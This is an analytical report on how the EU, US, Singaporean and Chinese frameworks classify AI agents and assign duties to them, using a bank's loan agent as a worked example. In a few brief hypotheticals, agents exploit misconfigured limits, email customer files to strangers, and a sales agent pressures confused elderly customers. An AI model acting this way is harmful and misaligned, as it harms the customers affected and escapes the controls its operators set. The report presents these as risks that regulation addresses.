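# Obligations for AI agents compared across the EU, US, Singaporean and Chinese frameworks

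## AI agents and the frameworks that apply to them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through software tools, over several steps. When a customer complains, for example, a chatbot can draft an apology, while an agent can also look up the order, read the returns policy, issue a refund and send the apology, without anyone at the company checking its work before the refund is paid.

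Government frameworks that apply to AI agents range from a binding statute to advice that a company is free to ignore. The European Union has the AI Act, a law about AI in general. The United States relies on voluntary guidance from its standards institute. Singapore and China each issued documents specifically about agents in 2026. A company whose agent works in all four places has to find out which requirements bind it, which ones a single engineering measure can satisfy, and where they differ. It can use a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. Whether engineers can use a crosswalk to decide what to build depends first on what an agent is and what kind of document each framework is.

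### The parts of an agent

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives the most concrete description of an agent. In it, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. They describe an agent as typically having at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

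The model is usually a general-purpose one, able to perform many kinds of task and to be built into many products. On its own it only produces text. The scaffolding, which is the software around the model, sends it the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then outputs a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as look up a customer or pay an invoice. The scaffolding runs the tool call, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, which selects the next step. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the scaffolding stops it, perhaps because the run has hit a limit on time or cost. Memory is whatever the scaffolding keeps for later runs, such as notes on a customer. A sub-agent is a second loop, with its own instructions and often fewer tools, which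 the first agent starts for one part of the work.

This division of labour matters for regulation because only the scaffolding can carry out the actions the model chooses. A spending limit is therefore more reliable in the scaffolding's code, where it applies whatever the model chooses, than in the model's instructions, which the model may not follow. A coded limit can still fail if it is misconfigured, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise firms to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The model and the scaffolding also tend to come from different companies, so the firm that can add the coded limit may know little about how the model behaves.

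The four jurisdictions describe agents differently. The US agencies require a specified goal and autonomous action. The European Commission's test is looser. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of answers for companies, it describes an agent as taking in information from its environment and executing actions that may affect it, and a function call counts as an action. The Commission also says the term has no legal definition. Singapore's framework, as quoted in Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), acknowledges that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and instead lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal. China's text, in the English translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, covers systems capable of "autonomous perception,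 memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

These differences matter only in borderline cases. A help-desk bot that makes one database call and then answers would fit the Commission's description. It would probably fall outside Singapore's because it does not take several steps, and arguably outside China's because it has no memory. A system that plans, remembers and spends money is an agent under all of these descriptions.

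### Why twenty actions differ from one answer

Much AI regulation assumes that an AI system produces an output for someone else to use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) defines an AI system as one that can "generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and the EU's AI Act uses a similar definition. With such a system, people can check the output before using it. A loan officer can review a credit score before acting on it, and a tester can collect and grade a thousand answers. A log has to record only the question and the reply.

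If an agent takes twenty actions and the fourteenth is a payment, a person who reads the summary at the end can discover a mistake but cannot prevent it. Errors also accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per step, it is about 36%. Real agents' steps are not independent, since a good agent notices some of its own mistakes and a bad early step makes later ones worse. Even so, a test of single answers is a poor guide to how well an agent performs whole tasks.

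A sequence of actions may be impermissible even when each action is permissible, and no test of single steps can detect this. For example, an agent with permission to read customer files and send email could email a file's contents to a stranger without exceeding either permission.

Human oversight of AI agents helps less than one might hope, because people tend to over-trust a system that has performed reliably before. After approving nineteen sensible steps, for example, a reviewer is less likely to scrutinise the twentieth properly. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) warns of this tendency, known as automation bias, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

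The European Commission's position is roughly that AI agents need no new law. It says agents are not a separate category under the AI Act, but that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover them, so the existing rules apply. This seems right as a reading of the Act's scope, but it leaves open how to apply the rules, for example which of an agent's actions a person must be able to oversee, or what counts as the output that someone has to test. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and its AI Office has issued a tender for technical help that includes a lot of work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

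### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state, and authorities can fine those that break it. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Their duties depend largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for it. The Act bans a few practices. Among the practices it allows, it places the strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. It also requires transparency about systems that talk to people or generate content, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

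These parts start at different times. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The transparency rules, which cover any agent meant to interact with people, followed on 2 August 2026. The high-risk requirements were due to start the same day, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed them. The European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring or recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety law, such as machinery.

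An agent that will later be classed as high-risk can therefore operate in the EU at the end of 2026 without meeting the requirements that matter most for it. Some duties already apply to providers of the models that agents are built on. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when regulators designate it as posing systemic risk, and providers of such models must account for agentic use when managing their risks.

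### NIST's framework and its work on agents

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after Congress asked for it in a 2020 act. The framework is voluntary and suits organisations of any size in any sector. Its core has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture, and applies across the other three. Map means working out a system's context and what could go wrong, Measure means assessing those risks, and Manage means acting on them. Each function divides into categories and subcategories, and a companion Playbook suggests ways to carry them out. Profiles adapt the framework to one kind of technology or setting. NIST released one for generative AI in July 2024 and published a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

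NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to a notice on the framework's page, but NIST's list of AI news included no new version at the start of December 2026. The stated reason for the revision is that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those changes have little to do with agents, though NIST may well make others. For now, anyone who maps an agent to the framework is using a text from January 2023, when hardly any company had an agent in commercial use.

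NIST's work specifically on agents is separate from the framework. On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme with NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with one another, and research on agent security and identity. It began with a request for information on agent security, with responses due in March; a concept paper on identity and authorisation, open for comment until April; and listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. More specific material followed in the autumn, when Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents, appeared in the same month as the joint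 document on incidents.

None of this binds a private company, but in practice it is not optional for everyone. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what purchasers demand, especially in regulated sectors such as finance. A bank examiner could therefore treat a voluntary practice as the normal standard of care. This is a forecast addressed to the firm's possible clients, and no supervisor has to follow it.

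### "AI" and "Super Intelligence" in US documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI", so readers will see the new terms in recent US documents. The order did not change the law. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that agencies must use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents as far as the law permits, but that it has the same statutory definition as AI and nobody has to rewrite old regulations or contracts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise on whether it should replace the statutory one.

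The new phrase is awkward because "superintelligence" already meant a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". The October document on incidents uses "SI agents" to mean AI agents in the ordinary sense, and the definition does not require superhuman ability.

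The order is also why CAISI, which launched the agent initiative in February, now appears on its own page as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It remains industry's main federal contact for testing and works through guidelines, evaluations and voluntary agreements with developers. The risk framework has kept its old name, even on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the institute retitled within a day of the order. Anyone building a crosswalk who searches for "AI agent" will find the February initiative but miss the October practices.

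### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that oversees the country's media and digital sector, wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA released version 1.5 in May. The framework builds on a general AI framework from 2020 and is meant for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they develop them in-house or buy them.

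Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI has four dimensions. First, an organisation should assess and limit the risks by choosing suitable uses and restricting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. Second, it should make people meaningfully accountable, which includes defining checkpoints where a person must approve before the agent continues. Third, it should apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as baseline tests and a list of approved services that the agent may reach. Fourth, it should equip end users to use agents responsibly, through transparency and training.

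Singapore's framework is voluntary. Although MDDI's announcement refers to measures that organisations "need to put in place", it describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures, and it mentions neither a start date nor a penalty. The framework is useful to engineers because IMDA wrote it with agents in mind, so it covers tool access and approval points, whereas older frameworks focus on outputs. Raji and Bashir considered it the only formal framework to address agentic AI explicitly, but that stopped being true in May.

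### China's Implementation Opinions

Three Chinese government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents on 8 May 2026: the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which steers economic planning; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The influence of the last two shows in how the text divides its 38 numbered points. Nineteen describe uses that the government wants to see, from crop advice to court paperwork, and nine concern technology, standards and industry growth. The other ten deal with security and governance, and they sort decisions by who may make them.

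The Opinions contain no date of entry into force, no penalties and no deadlines for companies. Several secondary accounts state that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026, but the text does not support this, and the date may belong to separate measures on human-like AI services. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which appears on the central government's website, calls the Opinions "guidelines". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) presents them as a measure to carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims for agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027.

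The wording of the Opinions also suggests that they do not bind companies themselves. Most of the verbs describe work for the state, such as exploring, studying, and accelerating research into policies and regulations. Point 11 comes closest to a command. Under it, the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant sector regulators are to decide which uses are permissible in sensitive sectors and impose measures such as registration with the authorities, tests and recalls. They are to do all of this "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so the power to compel a company comes from those other instruments. Point 3 supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, which would be binding once written.

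A company in China cannot safely disregard the Opinions, because they state the intentions of bodies that already regulate it under other laws. Geopolitechs expects them to lead to much stricter treatment of agents in finance, medicine and government than of office assistants. Until binding rules follow, though, a comparison of obligations should group the Opinions with the voluntary texts.

### Other jurisdictions

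Elsewhere, agents are mostly subject to general AI rules or to no AI rules. The table shows the position at the end of January 2026, shortly after Singapore published its framework.

| Jurisdiction | Main text | Legal force | Are agents named as a category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force from 22 January 2026 | Binding | No; the main categories are high-impact and generative AI |
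| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Statute without penalties | No; it covers AI technologies in general |
| United Kingdom | White paper of 2023 with principles for existing regulators | Not binding; each sector's own law still applies | No |
| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption of 2025 | Voluntary | No separate category |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 | Voluntary | No separate category |
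| US states | Separate statutes, such as the Colorado AI Act of 2024, whose start the legislature postponed | Binding within the state once in force | Not in Colorado, where the test is a "consequential decision", lending included |

### A loan agent in four jurisdictions

The differences between these texts are easier to see on one system, so consider a bank that lends to consumers in the EU, the United States, Singapore and China. It has an agent that handles small loans from start to finish, in four stages:

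1. The agent talks to the applicant, collects details of income and identity, and opens a file.
2. It queries a credit bureau, an outside company that keeps records of people's debts and repayments.
3. It sets a credit limit, or refuses the loan.
4. It pays the money into the applicant's account.

The bank rents a general-purpose model from another firm, and its own engineers wrote the scaffolding and connected the tools. At least three companies are therefore involved in every loan: the model's developer, the bank and the credit bureau. The agent keeps each applicant's file in memory, so the applicant can return the next day with a missing payslip.

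The four stages can involve twenty tool calls, as the agent checks the identity document, looks for existing accounts, repeats a failed query to the credit bureau, calculates what the applicant can afford and records the result. These calls differ greatly in the harm they can do. The bank can discard a wrong calculation, but a credit query may leave a mark on the applicant's record, depending on the country, and money sent to a stranger's account is hard to recover.

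In the EU, the duty to tell applicants that they are dealing with an AI already applies to this agent. The Act also treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the heavier requirements apply from 2 December 2027. In the United States, nothing from NIST binds the bank, but lending law does, whether a clerk or a machine makes the decision. The bank's examiners may also have read NIST's guidance. Singapore's framework is voluntary but fits the case closely. MDDI gives making a payment as an example of how an agent can change its environment, and an obvious place for a checkpoint is between the third and fourth stages.

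The Chinese framework is the least clear of the four on this use. Point 21 of the Opinions encourages financial agents that improve "risk identification in credit approval", which describes a system that assesses applications. It does not mention agents that also grant and pay out loans. Finance looks like a sensitive sector under point 11, but the Opinions do not list such sectors, and point 3 does not name finance among the fields for mandatory standards. The bank would have to ask its regulators whether they permit the use at all.

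## Which agents fall under which rules

The bank's loan agent is easy to classify in the EU because the AI Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Most agents do work that no such list mentions, so whether a rule covers them depends on the test it uses. The EU classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Singapore's framework and a US bank regulator put more weight on what an agent can do without approval and how much damage a mistake would cause. China sorts agents chiefly by sector. The choice of test matters little for a credit-scoring model, which has one purpose and no power to act, but the tests can give opposite answers for an agent with many purposes and a lot of power.

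### The EU test, in order

The most detailed guide to classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May and open for consultation until 23 July. The final guidelines were due on 2 February, according to a timeline by the law firm Arendt. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, but they had not appeared by early December. The final text will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow it.

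A company first has to determine whether its agent is an AI system. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. An agent that runs on a language model easily meets this definition. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) go through the definition element by element in *AI Agents Under EU Law* and conclude that "varying levels of autonomy" covers the whole range, from agents that ask for approval before every action to agents that never ask.

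Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, excludes systems that automatically execute operations under rules defined only by people. A program that pays every invoice matching a purchase order may therefore fall outside the Act, regardless of the amounts involved.

If the agent is an AI system, the company checks it against the practices that Article 5 bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine. The newest, which concerns AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. In its answers on agents, the Commission also identifies the bans on harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities as particularly relevant, and says that providers may need to design safeguards against both practices. For example, a sales agent told to raise revenue could find that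 confused elderly customers buy more under pressure, even if nobody at the company told it to look for them.

Small differences in technique can decide whether a ban applies. Employers may not use AI to infer their staff's emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. Using the same technique on customers is legal but usually high-risk. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts the way a person types as biometric data, but not the content of what they type. An agent that infers a customer's anger from the words of a complaint therefore falls under neither rule, but one that infers it from the rhythm of the keystrokes is usually high-risk.

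An agent that passes the bans can be high-risk by either of two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, where EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess that product. Article 6(2) covers systems whose intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The annex has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
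- employment
- essential services, both public and private
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The annex lists particular uses within each area, and the list is exhaustive, so working in one of these areas does not by itself make an agent high-risk. Some entries are narrow. For example, the bank's loan agent is high-risk because it assesses people, but one the bank intended only for lending to companies would not be. Under the draft's interpretation, this holds even if the agent also checks the finances of an owner backing the loan.

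Adding a human reviewer does not take an agent out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what a system is for, so having a loan officer approve every decision does not affect whether the use is listed as high-risk. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a provider cannot cite that oversight to argue that its system is not high-risk.

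A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among sub-agents. If a bank had one agent collect documents, another query the credit bureau and a third set the credit limit, the Commission would treat the three as a single system because together they shape one decision about one person. The bank could not exempt the first two by arguing that only the third assesses anyone. The Commission explicitly applies this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

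### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that is on the Annex III list but has little influence on the outcome. A system qualifies if it is intended to do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for a later assessment. There is no separate test of how risky the system is. But since this is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, the Commission says providers must read the conditions narrowly.

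The examples show how narrow the exemption is. A system can sort university applications by level of study, flag incomplete forms for staff to return, or convert visa documents to text and file them in fixed folders, and remain exempt. It loses the exemption if it also labels some of the documents "useful" and others "less useful", because that is a value judgement. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions counts as preparing for a decision, but recommending an outcome in the particular case counts as taking part in it.

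A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Scoring job applicants almost always fits this definition. One of the Commission's less obvious examples is a system that looks for unusual patterns in a company's hiring decisions. It would normally qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

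The draft is unclear about how far the exemption reaches for agents. One paragraph denies it to components whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Another allows it for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision. A third denies it to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning purpose. Read literally, the third paragraph would make a duplicate-file detector high-risk merely because an agent calls it, if the detector's own use is on the list. The Commission probably did not mean this, since the paragraph refers back to the discussion of combined systems (with the wrong paragraph number), but the final version should make that clear.

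The provider decides whether its system is exempt from the high-risk requirements. If it claims the exemption, it must write down its reasons before release, including why the system does no profiling, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can re-examine the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements. The transparency duties in Article 50 do not depend on whether an agent is high-risk.

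### An agent with no stated purpose

This procedure depends on the intended purpose, which under Article 3(12) comes from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider has to decide on that purpose before the agent goes on the market. This works well for a tool that only sorts CVs.

A general office agent might be sold with a browser and an email account but no specific purpose. A manager might ask it to pick the best five of eighty job applicants, which is a listed use, and then to book a train, which is not. The agent would use the same model, scaffolding and tools for both tasks, and the provider would have had to classify it months earlier without knowing that the manager would ask for either.

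To settle this, the European Commission looks at how the provider presents the product. If the materials describe a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent shortlisting candidates. On this view, the office agent is high-risk even when it is only booking trains.

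The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines the specific use and therefore defines the intended purpose, so a user who chooses a high-risk use may take on the provider's obligations. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to what the provider intends. The argument is stronger where the provider has actually excluded recruitment and the manager's company uses the tool for it anyway, because the Act shifts duties to a party that changes a system's purpose like this.

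Both answers create problems. The high-risk requirements are meant to make a system safe for its intended use, so a provider whose product is intended for every use would have to test it for hiring, lending, exam marking and many other uses. Most providers would presumably exclude those uses instead. The manager's company could then take on a provider's duties because of one typed instruction, perhaps without anyone there noticing.

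The Commission's approach also has a legal weakness. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose. The draft, however, uses foreseeability as a reason to treat a use as part of the intended purpose. A court might accept this where a provider says nothing about use in hiring and profits from it, but would have less reason to where the provider has discouraged that use and customers persist.

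The draft covers what providers write in their documents, so an engineer cannot tell from it what an agent has to refuse. A provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk class would be wise to back its written exclusions with a control in the scaffolding, such as one that stops the agent from ranking applicants. Without one, the provider's claim rests on documents that don't match what the product does whenever someone uploads CVs for it to rank.

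### The route through the underlying model

Under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, an agent's intended purpose does not matter. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold under Article 51(1)(b), using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) of that annex covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and access to tools. A fairly small model that is unusually good at long tasks with tools could therefore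 face the same duties as a much larger one.

This part of the Act comes closest to treating agency as a risk in itself, but designation does not distinguish between uses of the same model. One model can power both an assistant that corrects grammar and an agent that trades shares, and designation makes neither high-risk. The extra duties fall on the model's provider. Whoever evaluates the model also has to choose tools for the test, and these may be quite unlike the ones a bank connects later.

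### Whether most agents escape the high-risk class

One objection to the EU scheme is that most agents will never be high-risk, however much power they have. The taxonomy in Nannini and colleagues' paper gives this some support. Among its everyday categories, recruitment agents are high-risk outright, customer service agents only if they are part of credit or insurance decisions, and finance agents only if they assess creditworthiness. It lists no high-risk trigger for coding or sales agents. The taxonomy doesn't measure how many agents of each type are in use, but coding and customer service are substantial uses.

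The list appears to be limited on purpose, since the Commission says in the draft that this spares "the majority of AI systems", even within the eight areas, from unnecessary burdens. Agents outside the class remain subject to other laws. A customer service agent that handles orders has to comply with data protection law. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, can apply when a coding agent's work becomes part of such a product.

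The Commission's more general reply, that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents, establishes only that an agent is an AI system, which does not answer the objection. A coding agent that can delete a company's customer database is certainly an AI system, but it is subject to very few duties under the Act. Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars see a tension between the Act's assumption of a fixed risk profile and systems that adapt and delegate. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it, but each new entry must describe a use within one of the eight areas, so it could not add "any agent that can make irreversible changes without approval".

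How many agents fall outside the high-risk category will depend a lot on whether the final guidelines keep the rule about broadly presented systems. If they do, many general-purpose agents will be high-risk unless their providers restrict them, and the agents most likely to fall outside the category would be specialised ones with a narrow purpose and extensive permissions.

### Tests based on what an agent can do

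Under Singapore's voluntary framework, organisations judge how much harm an agent could do and how likely it is to go wrong, as there is no list of high-risk uses. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, gives access to sensitive data and external systems as examples of factors to consider. The potential harm also depends on whether the agent's actions can be reversed, since a deleted draft is easier to recover than a payment. Greater autonomy makes errors more likely, because an agent that plans its own steps has more ways to go wrong than one that follows a fixed procedure.

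The approach sets no thresholds, so two companies could assess the same agent and reach different conclusions. Engineers can, however, lower the assessed risk by removing a tool or making an action reversible. Under Annex III, the same changes would not usually affect an agent's class.

The United States has a similar test for part of its banking sector. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including agents. It covers lending, payments, fraud detection, customer service and other ordinary business, and provides an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The tier may reflect the potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much the bank has handed over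 to the software. Technical sophistication is not a factor, and the OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should adjust their work to the bank's size and complexity. Still, a bank will need an answer if its examiner asks how much authority an agent has. Firmer expectations may come later. In its April guidance on model risk, the OCC (2026) announced that it and other agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. For companies that the OCC does not supervise, NIST's AI Risk Management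 Framework has no equivalent of the OCC's tiers. It sets no risk classes and leaves each organisation to rank its own risks.

China's Implementation Opinions assign rules by both sector and impact. Point 11 provides for the stricter measures in sensitive sectors and bases its tiers on "application scenarios and potential impacts". For lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting of information, governance by platforms and industry self-regulation. Geopolitechs also expects energy, transport, the courts and public security to fall under the stricter measures. The Opinions do not define a middle tier or explain how to treat office work inside a sensitive sector.

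### Three agents compared

Suppose the bank has three more agents. A drafting assistant writes letters and reports, which employees edit and send themselves. A coding agent writes software, tests it and releases it to production (the live systems customers use). A payment agent follows fixed rules and pays any supplier's invoice below €10,000 that matches a purchase order. In the table, only the OCC's ranking of payments above drafting comes from a regulator. The other entries come from applying each framework's test to the facts.

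| Framework | Drafting assistant | Coding agent with production access | Rules-based payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk if its materials limit it to ordinary letters and reports; high-risk under the draft guidelines if the provider presents it as suitable for any task | Not high-risk, unless its purpose is a listed one, such as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure | Probably not an AI system |
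| Singapore | Low risk, unless it can read sensitive data | High risk: it changes live systems on its own, and some changes are hard to undo | High impact but lower likelihood; arguably not an agent, because it does no planning |
| China | Office work, so lower-risk, but inside a sensitive sector | Probably in the sensitive tier because of the sector | Probably in the sensitive tier, if following fixed rules counts as autonomous decision-making |
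| OCC | Lower | Higher | Higher than the drafting assistant |
| NIST | No class | No class | No class |

The EU and the OCC can differ on whether the drafting assistant or the payment agent needs stricter oversight. In the EU, the assistant could carry the heaviest duties of the three agents if its vendor advertises it for every kind of office work, while the payment agent has no duties under the Act. For the OCC, the payment agent may deserve more attention because, unlike the assistant, it can move money. The coding agent can probably do the most damage, but the EU's high-risk rules would normally not cover it.

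Tests of authority can understate the risk of an agent with few powers. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants but cannot send an email, spend money or change a record, and a person makes the final choice. It would look fairly safe on transfer of agency and human oversight, yet it could unfairly deny thousands of people an interview. Under the OCC and Singaporean frameworks, assessors can count this harm under consequences or impact, but only if they think to look for it, whereas Annex III lists the use in advance.

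The tests also treat human approval differently. If the bank requires an employee to approve every payment and software release, the OCC's examiners may see less risk, and Singapore's framework would treat the agents' reduced autonomy as lowering their risk. Under Annex III, approval would not change the loan agent's class. Using the same approval step in all its markets would therefore not necessarily reduce a bank's obligations in each one.

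Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory would supply most of the facts needed for these tests. For the EU, the bank should also include sales materials, because a sentence in a brochure can change an agent's class even if its code stays the same.

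## Who is responsible when several firms supply one agent

The EU AI Act's main roles, provider and deployer, fit a market in which one firm makes an AI system and another uses it. An agent can involve half a dozen parties, and the one that could most easily prevent a mistake may have no duty to do so. Even the bank's loan agent, a fairly simple case because the bank built it itself, depends on three companies.

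### The parties behind an agent

Six kinds of party can contribute to one agent:

- The model maker trains the general-purpose model.
- The agent builder writes the instructions and scaffolding, and connects the tools.
- The tool supplier runs a service that the agent calls, such as a credit bureau's database.
- The platform hosts agents or offers software for building them.
- The deploying firm uses the agent in its business.
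- The user gives the agent tasks or deals with it as a customer.

One firm often has several of these roles. For example, the bank is both the agent builder and the deploying firm. The loan applicant is a user.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) names all six parties in a diagram of the supply chain. Version 1.5 separated platforms from agent builders after feedback from more than 60 companies. The EU AI Act groups the same parties into fewer roles. China's binding rules come mainly from the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

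| Party | EU AI Act (binding) | Singapore (voluntary) | China's 2023 measures (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Provider of a general-purpose model; must document it for firms that build on it | Model developer | Provider, if it serves the public, including through a programming interface |
| Agent builder | Provider of the system; the heavier duties apply only if it is high-risk | System provider or app developer | Provider, if the agent generates content for the public |
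| Tool supplier | No role of its own, but needs a written agreement if its tool is part of a high-risk system | Tooling provider | No role of its own |
| Platform | No role of its own; a distributor if it resells high-risk agents | Platform provider | Provider, if it offers the generative service itself |
| Deploying firm | Deployer | Deployer; accountable for the agent's actions | User, and also a provider if it passes the service on to the public |
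| User | None if the use is personal | End user; should use the agent responsibly | User; must use the service lawfully |

Under the Govern function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, any organisation that adopts the framework should have policies for the risks of third-party software and data, and a plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems. The framework does not divide duties among suppliers.

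### Provider and deployer duties in the EU

Because the bank built the loan agent and put it into service under its own name, it is both the agent's provider and its deployer. From December 2027, as provider, it will have to manage the agent's risks, document how it works and complete a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before using it. As deployer, it will also have to follow its own instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the agent.

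The model maker is responsible only for the model. Since August 2025 it has had to give firms that build on the model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The bank would take on a model maker's duties only if it changed the model itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the change would normally have to use more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

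The EU AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately, so a firm that assembles an agent for its own use is the agent's provider. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the separation between provider and deployer "collapses" for agents assembled from several firms' parts. Their example is a deployer that takes a freely downloadable model, wraps it in software that runs it in a loop, and connects it to a live database. They see no clear framework in the Act for attributing responsibility for what this combination does, but under the rule above the deployer is also the agent's provider. Their objection is stronger for a firm that buys a finished agent and then changes what it can do.

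Article 25(1) covers some of those changes. A deployer, distributor or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The firms may allocate the obligations differently by contract.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
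3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it so.

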